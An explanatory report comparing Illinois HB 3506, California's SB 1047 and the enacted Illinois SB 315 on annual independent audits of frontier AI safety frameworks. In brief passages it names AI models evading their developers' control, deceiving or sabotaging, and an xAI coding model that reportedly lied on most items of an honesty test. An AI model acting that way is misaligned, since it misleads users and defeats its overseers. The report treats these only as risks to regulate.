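# Annual independent audits of frontier AI safety protocols under Illinois HB 3506

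## What is HB 3506, and did it become law?

Illinois House Bill 3506 would require the largest developers of artificial intelligence to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety rules. Rep. Daniel Didech, a Democrat from Buffalo Grove, filed it in February 2025. It did not become law. It passed one committee but never reached a vote of the full House, and it has been in the Rules Committee since April 2025. Illinois did get an audit requirement through a different bill, Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. That law requires annual independent audits starting in 2028, and Didech was its chief sponsor in the House.

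Both bills build on much the same kind of document, a developer's own written rules for managing severe risks from its AI models. HB 3506 uses the term "safety and security protocol" and SB 315 uses "frontier AI framework". Such a document typically sets out which dangers the company tests for, what test result it would consider intolerable, what it will do if a model reaches that point, and how it protects the model from theft. Some companies wrote these documents before any state required them. In a statement that appears in Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, counted publishing a safety framework among the practices "leading labs already follow voluntarily". Publication gives customers and governments something to hold a company to, but it doesn't show whether the company does what it promised,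 which an audit should check.

A compliance audit is an outside check of whether a company did what a rule, or its own protocol, requires. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help build a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that scores above a certain level. Running that test is a model evaluation. The compliance auditor later checks whether the company ran the test before release, kept the results and respected its own cutoff. A company with a weak protocol can still pass such an audit. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape SB 315, told Capitol News Illinois, in an article republished by WTTW News as *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), that a developer could do everything in its framework, have the auditor confirm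 it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world".

### Whom HB 3506 covered and what it required

The bill's first version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), applied to anyone who had trained a foundation model (an AI model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks) with computing power worth $100 million or more at the market price of cloud computing. Didech replaced that test a month later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025) defined a "large developer" as one that had developed a foundation model with at least $5 million of computing power and, within the preceding 12 months, had used at least $100 million of computing power in total to develop foundation models.

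The new test would have changed which companies were covered. A company that spent $100 million across a dozen mid-sized models in a year would have been covered only under the second version. A company that trained one enormous model and then stopped would have been covered indefinitely under the first version but for only a year under the second. The amendment also specified when to price the computing, which the original had left open. Neither version had a revenue test, so a well-funded start-up with no sales could have been covered.

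The protocol had to address "critical risk", meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, through listed kinds of incident. These were the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack, and serious criminal conduct by a model acting with little human involvement. The original list also included a model "evading the control of its developer or user". The amendment removed this and instead required developers to explain how their testing accounts for it.

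A covered company had to write, publish and follow a protocol, and publish any material change within 30 days. At least every 90 days, it had to publish a report giving the conclusions of its risk assessments and its reasons for releasing any model riskier than those already in use. It had to retain the auditor once a year. It also had to give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns about critical risk, and send monthly updates to anyone who had raised one. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for breaches of the protocol, reporting or audit duties. The bill also listed factors for courts to consider when deciding whether a developer had been negligent about critical risks, starting with the quality of the developer's protocol and its adherence to it. An auditor's finding of noncompliance could therefore have mattered in a private lawsuit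 too.

### How the bill stalled

According to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025), Didech filed the bill on February 7, 2025. On March 11 it went to the House committee on cybersecurity, data analytics and information technology, where Didech was vice-chair. The committee adopted the amendment and approved the bill by 7 votes to 4 on March 20. The bill had its second reading on March 26, and the House then held it on the calendar. On April 8 Didech filed a second *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), another complete replacement of the text, which went back to the committee. Three days later the bill and the unadopted amendment both returned to the Rules Committee. The record cites House Rule 19(a), which covers bills that miss a deadline, for the bill's return.

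That record does not include a reason for the stall, but the bill seems to have run out of time. The sponsor filed a complete rewrite three days before a deadline, probably while still negotiating, and the committee did not act on it before the deadline. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, calling it "inherently problematic from a compliance perspective" and warning about trade secrets. One business lobby's opposition hardly explains why the bill never got a floor vote in a chamber with a large Democratic majority.

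The only later entry is from January 21, 2026, when Rep. Matt Hanson signed on as a co-sponsor. Illinois bills carry over from the first year of a two-year General Assembly to the second, so Hanson could still join, but they do not carry over into the next General Assembly. HB 3506 will lapse unless the House takes it up before the 104th General Assembly ends in January 2027. With SB 315 already law, there is little reason to expect the House to do so. Neither HB 3506 nor HB 4705, a later Didech bill, became the audit law.

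### How SB 315 passed

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill on the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). It stalled on April 11, 2025, the same day as HB 3506. In May 2026 senators revived it and replaced its contents, a common way to move a new proposal through the Illinois legislature late in a session. The Senate already had an AI bill with the same title as the eventual act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) shows that bill going back to committee on May 22, the day after SB 315 passed the Senate.

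The rest took under three weeks. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a log of every action on the bill, Sen. Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first of four floor amendments on May 11. The Senate adopted all four on May 21 and passed the bill the same day, 52 to 5. House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch was briefly the chief House sponsor before handing that role to Didech, also on May 21. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 on May 27.

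Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as July 7, but WTTW News carried a report and a dated photograph from the signing ceremony on July 6, a Monday. The Senate sponsor's announcement also places the signing on a Monday.

Didech was actively involved in the bill. When industry groups attacked the audit requirement, House legal staff and a working group of lawmakers looked into whether any firms could do such audits. Didech told Capitol News Illinois that, given the small specialist firms and large accounting firms in the field, "we were comfortable keeping it in the bill". Later amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications in response to Senate Republicans, Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency.

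OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and Anthropic is "proud to have been the first AI lab" to do so, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Trade associations opposed the bill. In an analysis written shortly before the signing, the law firm Akerman lists the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the technology executives' group TechNet, and Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon. Their shared complaint was about auditing. NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues”* (2026) reported that industry groups at the House hearing mostly accepted the bill's goals but thought the audits premature, since no formal system exists for certifying independent AI auditors. NetChoice (2026), another trade association, told the same committee that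 the audit requirement was "an impossible compliance burden". It also complained of vague terms, quoting "meaningful human oversight", which the act uses but does not define, and "unreasonable catastrophic risk", which does not appear in the act.

SB 315 passed easily and HB 3506 did not, although both bills required audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2025) lists Norine Hammond and Jeff Keicher, both Republicans, among the four votes against HB 3506. Fourteen months later both co-sponsored SB 315, as did the Republican leaders of both chambers. Two things had changed in between. First, California and New York had enacted their own frontier AI laws in late 2025. SB 315 copied most of its definitions and duties from them, so its rules were already familiar to large developers, whereas HB 3506 had no such template. Second, OpenAI had come to see matching state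 laws as a route to a national standard, a strategy it called "reverse federalism". According to WTTW News, lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Didech, the sponsor, would have preferred Congress to act. Akerman quotes Didech as saying "The states shouldn't be doing this," and explaining that Congress had not taken up the issue and the technology was moving too fast to wait.

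SB 315 was also narrow. Its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. Akerman estimates that there are perhaps a dozen such companies.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

The audit duty is enacted but not yet in force. News reports have given both January 2027 and January 2028 as the law's start, and each date is right for part of it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large frontier developers must then file ownership disclosures with the state, and the whistleblower protections begin. The duty to publish a framework starts on January 1, 2028. The duty to retain an auditor starts on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever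 is later.

No lawsuit against the act appears to have been filed by early December 2026, but the federal government has gone to court over another state's AI law. A December 2025 executive order directed agencies to work toward overriding state AI laws, and the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department joined a suit in April 2026 by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado repealed that law before it took effect and passed a smaller one.

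Illinois could be the next state to face a federal challenge, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The firm noted that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York laws, but thought the Illinois act "may be more exposed" because it requires an annual audit. It reasoned that the administration favors voluntary arrangements with AI companies, and that an audit mandate is more burdensome than what the administration seems to want from states. The firm named no legal doctrine under which the audit would fail, and it called the prospect of a challenge "far from clear".

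Akerman reviewed the possible constitutional challenges and expects the act to survive. Under the First Amendment, courts are lenient toward laws that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information", and Akerman places safety frameworks, audit results and incident reports in that category. The Colorado law was different, since xAI could argue that it forced developers to take sides on which kinds of discrimination are acceptable. A claim that the act is too vague would face the looser standard that courts apply to civil regulation. A claim that it burdens interstate commerce would be harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court urged "extreme caution" before striking down state laws that do not discriminate against out-of-state businesses.

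This argument is mostly persuasive, but the audit report fits the "purely factual" category least well. The auditor must judge whether the company has "substantially complied", and the company must publish that judgment. TechNet objected in committee that auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. A challenger could turn that objection into a First Amendment argument that would not apply to the California and New York laws, which require no annual audit. So Wilson Sonsini may be right about the extra exposure, even if the risk of losing in court looks modest.

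Congress could override the audit requirement more directly. In June 2026 Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft targets state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, and calls its prospects uncertain. If Congress passed a three-year preemption in 2027, it would still be in force in January 2028, when the Illinois audits are due to start. The draft also provides for independent verification organizations, so outside checks might continue in some federal form. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork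 of state laws to outlast the election but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

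## What would the auditor have had to check, and who would have seen the report?

Section 25 of the bill, as introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, required a developer to hire "a reputable third-party auditor" at least once every calendar year to write a report. The auditor had to assess whether the developer had complied with its safety and security protocol and list any breaches. The auditor also had to report any parts of the protocol that were too unclear to check, and any cases where the developer might have made misleading statements or improper redactions.

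### What went into the report

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to check compliance. The cheapest is to grade each commitment as the company wrote it, which leaves a lot to interpretation. A more rigorous method is to turn each commitment into controls, which are specific practices a reviewer can look for, and then test a random selection of them. If a company promises to keep its safety case (the documented argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release, the controls might include two named employees who monitor it and a meeting after each release. HB 3506 left the choice of method open.

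Auditors in other fields would normally want vague commitments clarified before starting an audit. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains in its guidance on the assurance standard ISAE 3000 that an auditor needs "suitable criteria" to measure against, and that vague descriptions of expectations don't qualify. Under HB 3506, the auditor would have carried out the audit anyway and reported the vague passages. Homewood and colleagues suggest much the same approach to improve the next version of a company's framework.

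A dispute from February 2026 shows how hard this part of the job could be. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report on a coding model, describes the model as the first the company treated as "High capability in the Cybersecurity domain". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model that OpenAI had not applied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied any violation, called its framework's wording "ambiguous", and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who read the same documents, said "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

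An auditor would have had to decide whether a passage in the protocol was unclear or the company had failed to comply with it. Calling the passage unclear would have spared the company a finding of noncompliance, so companies would have had a reason to argue for ambiguity whenever they risked such a finding.

The introduced bill also required the auditor to report "ambiguous compliance", a phrase that Didech's first amendment dropped. This was different from the point about unclear wording, because a protocol can be clear while the facts are in doubt. OpenAI said that it had no definitive way to measure whether a model can work independently for long periods, and relied on proxy tests. So even on OpenAI's own reading of its framework, an auditor might not have known whether the company had complied. The amended bill had no category for such doubt, but it didn't stop an auditor from explaining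 the problem.

The bill barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about their protocols, periodic risk reports and test records. Developers could redact what they published where reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They had to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allowed. Unlike outside readers, the auditor could compare the redacted and full versions. To report a possible violation, the auditor needed only to believe that the developer "may have violated" these rules.

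### An invented example

A developer might promise in its protocol to test every model for biological-weapon assistance before release and to fix serious flaws "promptly". During the year, it might then release one model two weeks before finishing the test and take 40 days to fix a serious flaw in another.

The early release is noncompliance. The promise is clear, and two dates settle the matter.

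The 40-day fix probably belongs under unclear wording, because the protocol sets no deadline. A company that took four days and one that took 40 could both say they acted promptly. The auditor might reach a firmer view if the developer's internal procedures set a target of, say, 14 days, but would then have to decide whether those procedures are part of the protocol.

Neither fact alone is a misleading statement or an improper redaction. The developer would make a misleading statement if its next public report said that all its models had passed testing before release, and the people responsible knew otherwise. An honest mistake would not count, because the bill covered only knowing falsehoods. Blacking out the date the test ended and calling it a trade secret would be an improper redaction.

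The auditor would not have to say whether the biological-weapon test was adequate. A developer that asked the model five easy questions and recorded a pass before release would have kept its promise.

### Access and penalties

The developer had to give the auditor everything it produced to comply with the act, plus "any other materials reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The compliance documents included the protocol, the periodic reports and the test records, which had to be detailed enough for qualified outsiders to repeat the tests. The other materials matter more, because a developer's compliance documents are unlikely to contain evidence that it broke a commitment.

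Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence by how close it gets to daily practice. Organization charts and board minutes show who is responsible for what. Internal reports and approval emails show whether a procedure exists, while staff interviews and walkthroughs show whether people follow it. System logs and direct tests of the model can confirm the company's claims about its technology. Which evidence is "reasonably necessary" therefore depends on the promise the auditor is checking. In the invented example, a log of the test run would be decisive, while an organization chart would be useless.

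The wording leaves some doubt about whether the auditor could interview employees, since an employee's recollection is not obviously a "material". The bill also had no procedure for settling disagreements about access. If the developer refused access, the auditor could say so in the report, and the attorney general could sue because the refusal would violate Section 25.

A court could set a penalty of up to $1 million and had to consider how severe the violation was and whether it caused, or could have caused, a critical risk to materialize. The penalty for the early release in the example could have been higher if the finished test had shown the model to be dangerous. But even the maximum was only 1% of the $100 million in annual computing costs that brought a company under the amended bill. The penalty clause did not cover Section 20, on redactions. The auditor had to look for improper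 redactions, but the attorney general could seek only an injunction or a declaration, not a penalty, unless the redactions were so heavy that the developer had in effect failed to publish.

### How the public lost access to the report

The bill as introduced required the developer to publish the audit report within 90 days of its completion. It set no deadline for completing the audit, so a slow audit could have delayed publication without violating the bill.

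The first amendment, which the committee adopted in March 2025, kept the publication requirement. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, the amendment also required the auditor to employ or contract with people who had expertise in corporate compliance and in the technical safety of foundation models. It let auditors make their own redactions, for instance to protect trade secrets in their methods.

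The second amendment, which the House never adopted, removed the publication requirement. Its text, also from the Illinois General Assembly, required the developer to keep the report for five years and let the attorney general inspect it on request. The public would no longer have seen the report. The attorney general would have gained little, since the earlier versions already allowed inspection of the full text of any redacted document. The amendment kept the rule on auditors' redactions, which refers to information that the developer "is required to publish" under the subsection that no longer required publication. This leftover wording suggests that Didech's drafters made the change in a hurry.

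The legislative record gives no reason for making the audit confidential. Miller (2025), in *AI safety bill advances to Illinois House floor*, reported that the committee approved the bill after Didech agreed to keep working on amendments. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce objected to the bill partly over trade secrets, and a confidential audit largely meets that objection, so the change was most likely a concession to business. The same amendment made the periodic reports due every 180 days instead of every 90 and added customer and employee privacy to the grounds for redaction.

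Homewood and colleagues note that staff may speak more openly to a reviewer whose findings stay private, and that confidentiality lowers the risk to the company's reputation. But customers and the public then get no assurance. Even the "minimalist" approach in their paper has the company publicly acknowledge that a review took place, which the second amendment to the bill did not require. The attorney general could ask for the report but would often have no particular reason to.

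Didech again proposed an unpublished audit in a new bill, HB 4705. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026) shows that Didech filed the bill on January 29, 2026, that it went to a civil judiciary committee on March 4, and that it returned to the Rules Committee on March 27 without a recorded vote. Ten representatives became co-sponsors on May 8, three days before senators began turning SB 315 into an AI bill, but HB 4705 went no further.

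HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, widened the auditor's role in one respect. The auditor had to assess whether redactions were reasonable and whether any of the developer's statements "may be false or misleading", even without suspecting that the developer knew they were false. The drafting was again loose. The bill defined a "public safety and child protection plan", but its audit section referred to a "public safety plan", so it was unclear whether the auditor had to check promises about children.

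| | Introduced bill | First amendment | Second amendment | HB 4705 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date filed | February 2025 | March 2025 | April 2025 | January 2026 |
| "Ambiguous compliance" | Included | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Misleading statements | Knowing only | Knowing only | Knowing only | Any |
| Expertise | No rule | Compliance and technical | Compliance and technical | Compliance and technical |
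| Readers of the report | Public | Public | Attorney general, on request | Attorney general, on request |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million per violation |

### Promises that developers write themselves

Every version of the bill had the auditor check developers only against their own promises, so a developer worried about a bad report could promise less. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's monitoring, Gallagher argues that auditing can't solve the problem "if the standards being audited against are hollow". Gallagher's main example is Anthropic, which published a separate document to satisfy California's SB 53 shortly before the law began requiring companies to follow their published frameworks. Gallagher calls this document much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible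 Scaling Policy and expects that an auditor would find Anthropic in compliance with it.

Other evidence suggests that companies may weaken their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that some companies appeared to have weakened their commitments without explaining why.

HB 3506 offered some protection against this. Its definition of a protocol listed 13 required topics, or 12 after the first amendment, so a brief statement of good intentions would not have qualified. Besides usual contents such as risk thresholds and security measures, the protocol had to include a justification for the thresholds, the procedure for deciding on release, and a plan for emergencies. The amended wording defined the protocol as the documents "used by a large developer to manage critical risks", so a company that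 ran its safety work from a detailed policy would arguably have had trouble presenting a thinner one as its protocol. The developer also had to state the conditions under which it could change the protocol, and an auditor could have reported a change that violated them.

The bill listed the topics a protocol had to cover but let the developer decide how strict to be on each. The auditor didn't have to check that the protocol covered them. A protocol with no thresholds would have violated the bill, but a developer that followed it would still have complied with "its safety and security protocol". The attorney general would have had to notice the missing thresholds without the auditor's help. Reporting unclear wording would not have solved this, because a protocol can state weak commitments clearly.

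Section 35(c), the list of negligence factors, gave developers a better reason to write a serious protocol because courts could weigh its quality. Courts could also compare how the developer managed critical risks with how other developers did. A company with a weak protocol might pass every audit and still have to defend that protocol after a disaster.

This pressure has limits. Buchalter's *Franchise Frontlines* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a recent case about security guards in which the court restated the Illinois rule that a company's internal guidelines do not generally create a legal duty. Breaking them can matter only to whether the company breached a duty it already had. Section 35(c) is similar, so an injured person would still have had to establish the duty. The factors also conflict, because an ambitious protocol looks better in court but gives the developer more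 promises to break. Comparison with competitors helps only while some of them adopt ambitious protocols.

The best reason to audit self-written promises anyway is that companies seem to break them, according to Gallagher's own evidence. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. An auditor under HB 3506 would have had to assess that explanation, and under the first two versions of the bill the public could have read the result.

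The objection is therefore a better argument for adding minimum standards than for dropping the audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to assess companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as their own policies. But according to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. HB 4705 contained a general rule instead. A developer's plan had to be good enough to prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk" if carried out successfully, and the developer could not deploy a model that posed such a risk. The bill did not require the auditor to check either duty.

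### Terms the bill left open

HB 3506 did not define "reputable" or create a license or register of auditors. Each developer would have decided for itself which auditors were reputable, though the attorney general could have challenged that decision later.

The bill also had no conflict-of-interest rule. The term "third-party" rules out the developer's own staff, but not a firm that earns most of its income from advising the developer. The bill's definition of a protocol mentions "financially disinterested third parties", but the drafters did not apply that language to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend much more, including disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

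HB 3506 set no audit standard and gave no state agency the power to write one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that standardized external audits of these frameworks do not exist, so auditors would have had no established standard to use. An auditor would have had to decide how many records to sample, how certain to be before reporting a breach, and whether to report a test that finished an hour late. Two competent auditors could therefore have reached different conclusions about the same company.

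## How does the clause compare with California's SB 1047 and the law Illinois enacted?

California's SB 1047 had already dealt with some of the questions that HB 3506 left open, such as who sets the audit standard. The legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Sen. Scott Wiener, in August 2024, and Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. HB 3506 repeats two of that bill's findings about the benefits and dangers of AI almost word for word, with "Illinoisans" in place of "Californians". It also uses the term "safety and security protocol" and a similar list of factors for judging whether a developer took reasonable care, but its audit clause is quite different.

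### What SB 1047's auditor would have checked

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required developers of the largest models to retain a third-party auditor every year from January 1, 2026. The auditor had to check compliance with "the requirements of this section", which contained nearly all of a developer's safety duties. Some were easy to verify, such as keeping test records and reporting safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. But the auditor also had to judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care to keep its models from posing unreasonable risks of "critical harm" (roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage), and whether it had released a model that posed such a risk, which the act prohibited.

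The main difference between the two bills is that HB 3506's auditor compared a developer's conduct with the developer's own document, while SB 1047's auditor also had to apply a legal standard that the developer had not written and could not weaken. That made the California audit more relevant to safety but harder to do. An auditor can check a log to see whether a test took place before release, but experts could easily disagree about whether the release was reasonable. An auditor might have avoided that question by concentrating on procedure, since the report had to assess the developer's "steps to comply".

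SB 1047 was also stricter about vague promises. Protocols had to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. An unclear passage was therefore a violation, whereas HB 3506 only required the auditor to report it afterwards. In the invented example of the early release and the 40-day fix, an auditor under SB 1047 would have recorded the early release as noncompliance, faulted "promptly" as too vague, and asked whether it was reasonable to release a model before finishing its biological-weapon test.

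SB 1047 required the audit report to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it had given senior staff real authority over compliance. The report also had to list any noncompliance, recommend improvements and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, though the bill set no deadline, and show the attorney general the full version on request. Unlike HB 3506, SB 1047 also required a senior executive to sign an annual statement assessing the risk that following the protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm.

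SB 1047 did not specify what qualifications auditors needed or which conflicts of interest would disqualify them. It left those matters to California's Government Operations Agency, which had to issue binding audit rules by January 1, 2027, and update them annually, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Audits were to begin in 2026, so the first ones could have taken place up to a year before the rules existed, with only "best practices for auditors" as a guide. The bill also cited the wrong subdivision for these rules. It required auditors to follow regulations issued under subdivision (d) of another section, which covers computing thresholds, instead of subdivision (e), which covers audits.

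SB 1047's penalties could have been much larger than those in HB 3506. A first violation could have cost a developer up to 10% of the price of the computing power used to train the model, and later ones up to 30%. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum in HB 3506. But these penalties would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its audit without causing either would more likely have faced an injunction. Auditors could also have been fined, for instance for reckless violations, while neither Illinois text provides for fining auditors.

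### An earlier draft, the veto and two laws without audits

An earlier draft of SB 1047 would have given auditors much more power by letting them block a model's release. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a June 2024 bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version in which audits began in 2028. Developers would have needed a certificate of compliance before releasing a covered model, issued by an auditor accredited by a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The final bill moved the start of audits up to 2026 but dropped both the certificate and the accreditation.

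Newsom did not mention audits in his veto message of September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost rather than how people used them. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

California and New York then enacted SB 53 and the RAISE Act in 2025. Advocates had pushed for an audit requirement, but neither final law included one, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The reasons are unclear. Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, had an obvious incentive to send Newsom a lighter bill after the veto. Trade groups later complained in Illinois that nobody certifies AI auditors, and that complaint applied equally in California and New York.

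### What SB 315 requires

Under SB 315, the auditor checks whether the company complied with Section 10 of the act. The auditor does not have to test any model, so the law firm DLA Piper (2026) is misleading when it describes the required audits as audits "of artificial intelligence (AI) models".

Section 10(d) has the same wording in the public act as in the engrossed bill that the Senate sent to the House. Much of it resembles SB 1047. Both require "an independent audit of compliance" with a section of the statute, an assessment of internal controls that covers the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and a lead auditor's signature. Both also require the developer to keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. The drafters evidently worked from SB 1047 or a bill derived from it. The rule on technical expertise is closer to HB 3506, whose first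 amendment also referred to experts in model safety.

In substance, however, SB 315 is closer to HB 3506. Section 10 mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow its own frontier AI framework, so the auditor, as under HB 3506, mostly compares the company's conduct with its own promises. The section imposes no duty of reasonable care and does not ban the release of dangerous models.

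The auditor's job is still somewhat wider than under HB 3506. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including risk thresholds, security and the internal use of its models. Because the audit covers all of Section 10, the auditor must check whether any topic is missing, which HB 3506's auditor did not have to do. But the company only has to describe its approach, so even a weak one meets this requirement. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements, except reasonable ones made in good faith, and limits redactions, so the auditor must check compliance with both rules.

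SB 315 is more lenient about small failures than HB 3506 or SB 1047. Both earlier bills required instances of noncompliance to be reported, with no exception for minor ones. Under SB 315, the auditor assesses whether the company has "substantially complied" and must describe and explain only "material deviations". This keeps minor lapses such as late forms out of the report, but it gives the auditor discretion over what to omit. The act also doesn't require frameworks to be specific or auditors to report vague passages. In the invented example, an auditor under SB 315 would probably report the early release as a material deviation but could omit the 40-day fix.

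The independence rules are firmer than those in HB 3506. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Read literally, that would let a firm conduct the audit without such experts if it had used them before. HB 3506 as amended required the auditor to have a technical expert and a compliance expert for the audit.

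A developer can be fined for violations that include failing to have an audit or to follow its own framework, up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one. It may eventually be able to satisfy the act by complying with a federal regime, but only if that regime also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

### Who can see the evidence and the full report

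SB 315 entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full versions of anything the company published with redactions. The company may require the auditor to read these on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The late amendments on auditors' qualifications also clarified how to protect proprietary information, according to The X Radio.

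The limits make sense because a leaked security plan could help someone steal a model. But an auditor who cannot keep notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding months later. Another part of the act exempts auditors' "work papers" and notes from public records requests if the state obtains them, so the drafters evidently expected auditors to keep such records.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Section 10(d)(4)(B) of the act, in the Illinois General Assembly's text, also lets both offices see the report on request, but "with redactions". This right of access seems to achieve nothing, because both offices will already have the redacted copy.

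SB 1047 and the last version of HB 3506 would both have given the attorney general the "unredacted" report. SB 315, the law Illinois enacted, gives the attorney general only a redacted one, though it gives the public more than HB 3506's final text would have. The change to the attorney general's access was probably deliberate, but SB 315 also exempts "any unredacted version" of the audit report in the state's possession from public records disclosure, which suggests that the drafters thought the state might hold one. The attorney general could presumably demand the full report during a lawsuit, but would first have to decide to sue on the basis of the redacted one.

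Redactions can remove important evidence from a published report. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR published a voluntary assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had secured the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material, but SB 315 gives auditors no such right. The developer has to describe and justify its own redactions, and the following year's auditor could check whether they were proper.

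### The three clauses side by side

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | HB 3506 (April 2025 text) | SB 315 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of a model trained with over 10^26 operations and costing over $100 million, or of certain fine-tuned versions | Developers with one model costing at least $5 million and total computing of at least $100 million in 12 months | Developers of a model trained with over 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million |
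| Object of the audit | The statute's safety duties, including reasonable care | The developer's own protocol, plus misleading statements and redactions | Section 10, chiefly the duty to write and follow a framework |
| Auditor's qualifications | Left to state rules | "Reputable", with compliance and technical experts | "Demonstrated competence", with experience of using technical experts |
| Independence | "Independent"; details left to state rules | "Third-party" only | No financial interest; no pay tied to results |
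| Access | Unredacted materials as necessary | Compliance documents and other necessary materials | Necessary materials, with limits on notes, copies and removal |
| Publication | Redacted report public; full report to attorney general on request | None; full report to attorney general on request | Redacted report public within 30 days |
| Maximum penalty for the developer | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, if harm or imminent threat | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
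| First audits | From January 2026 | No date in the audit section | From January 2028 |

### Models below the threshold

Newsom's objection to size thresholds looks stronger after a disclosure from Anthropic on December 4, 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 315 uses that figure to define a frontier model. The act also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward), but these models still fall outside the definition. Anthropic has said its figures include such training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

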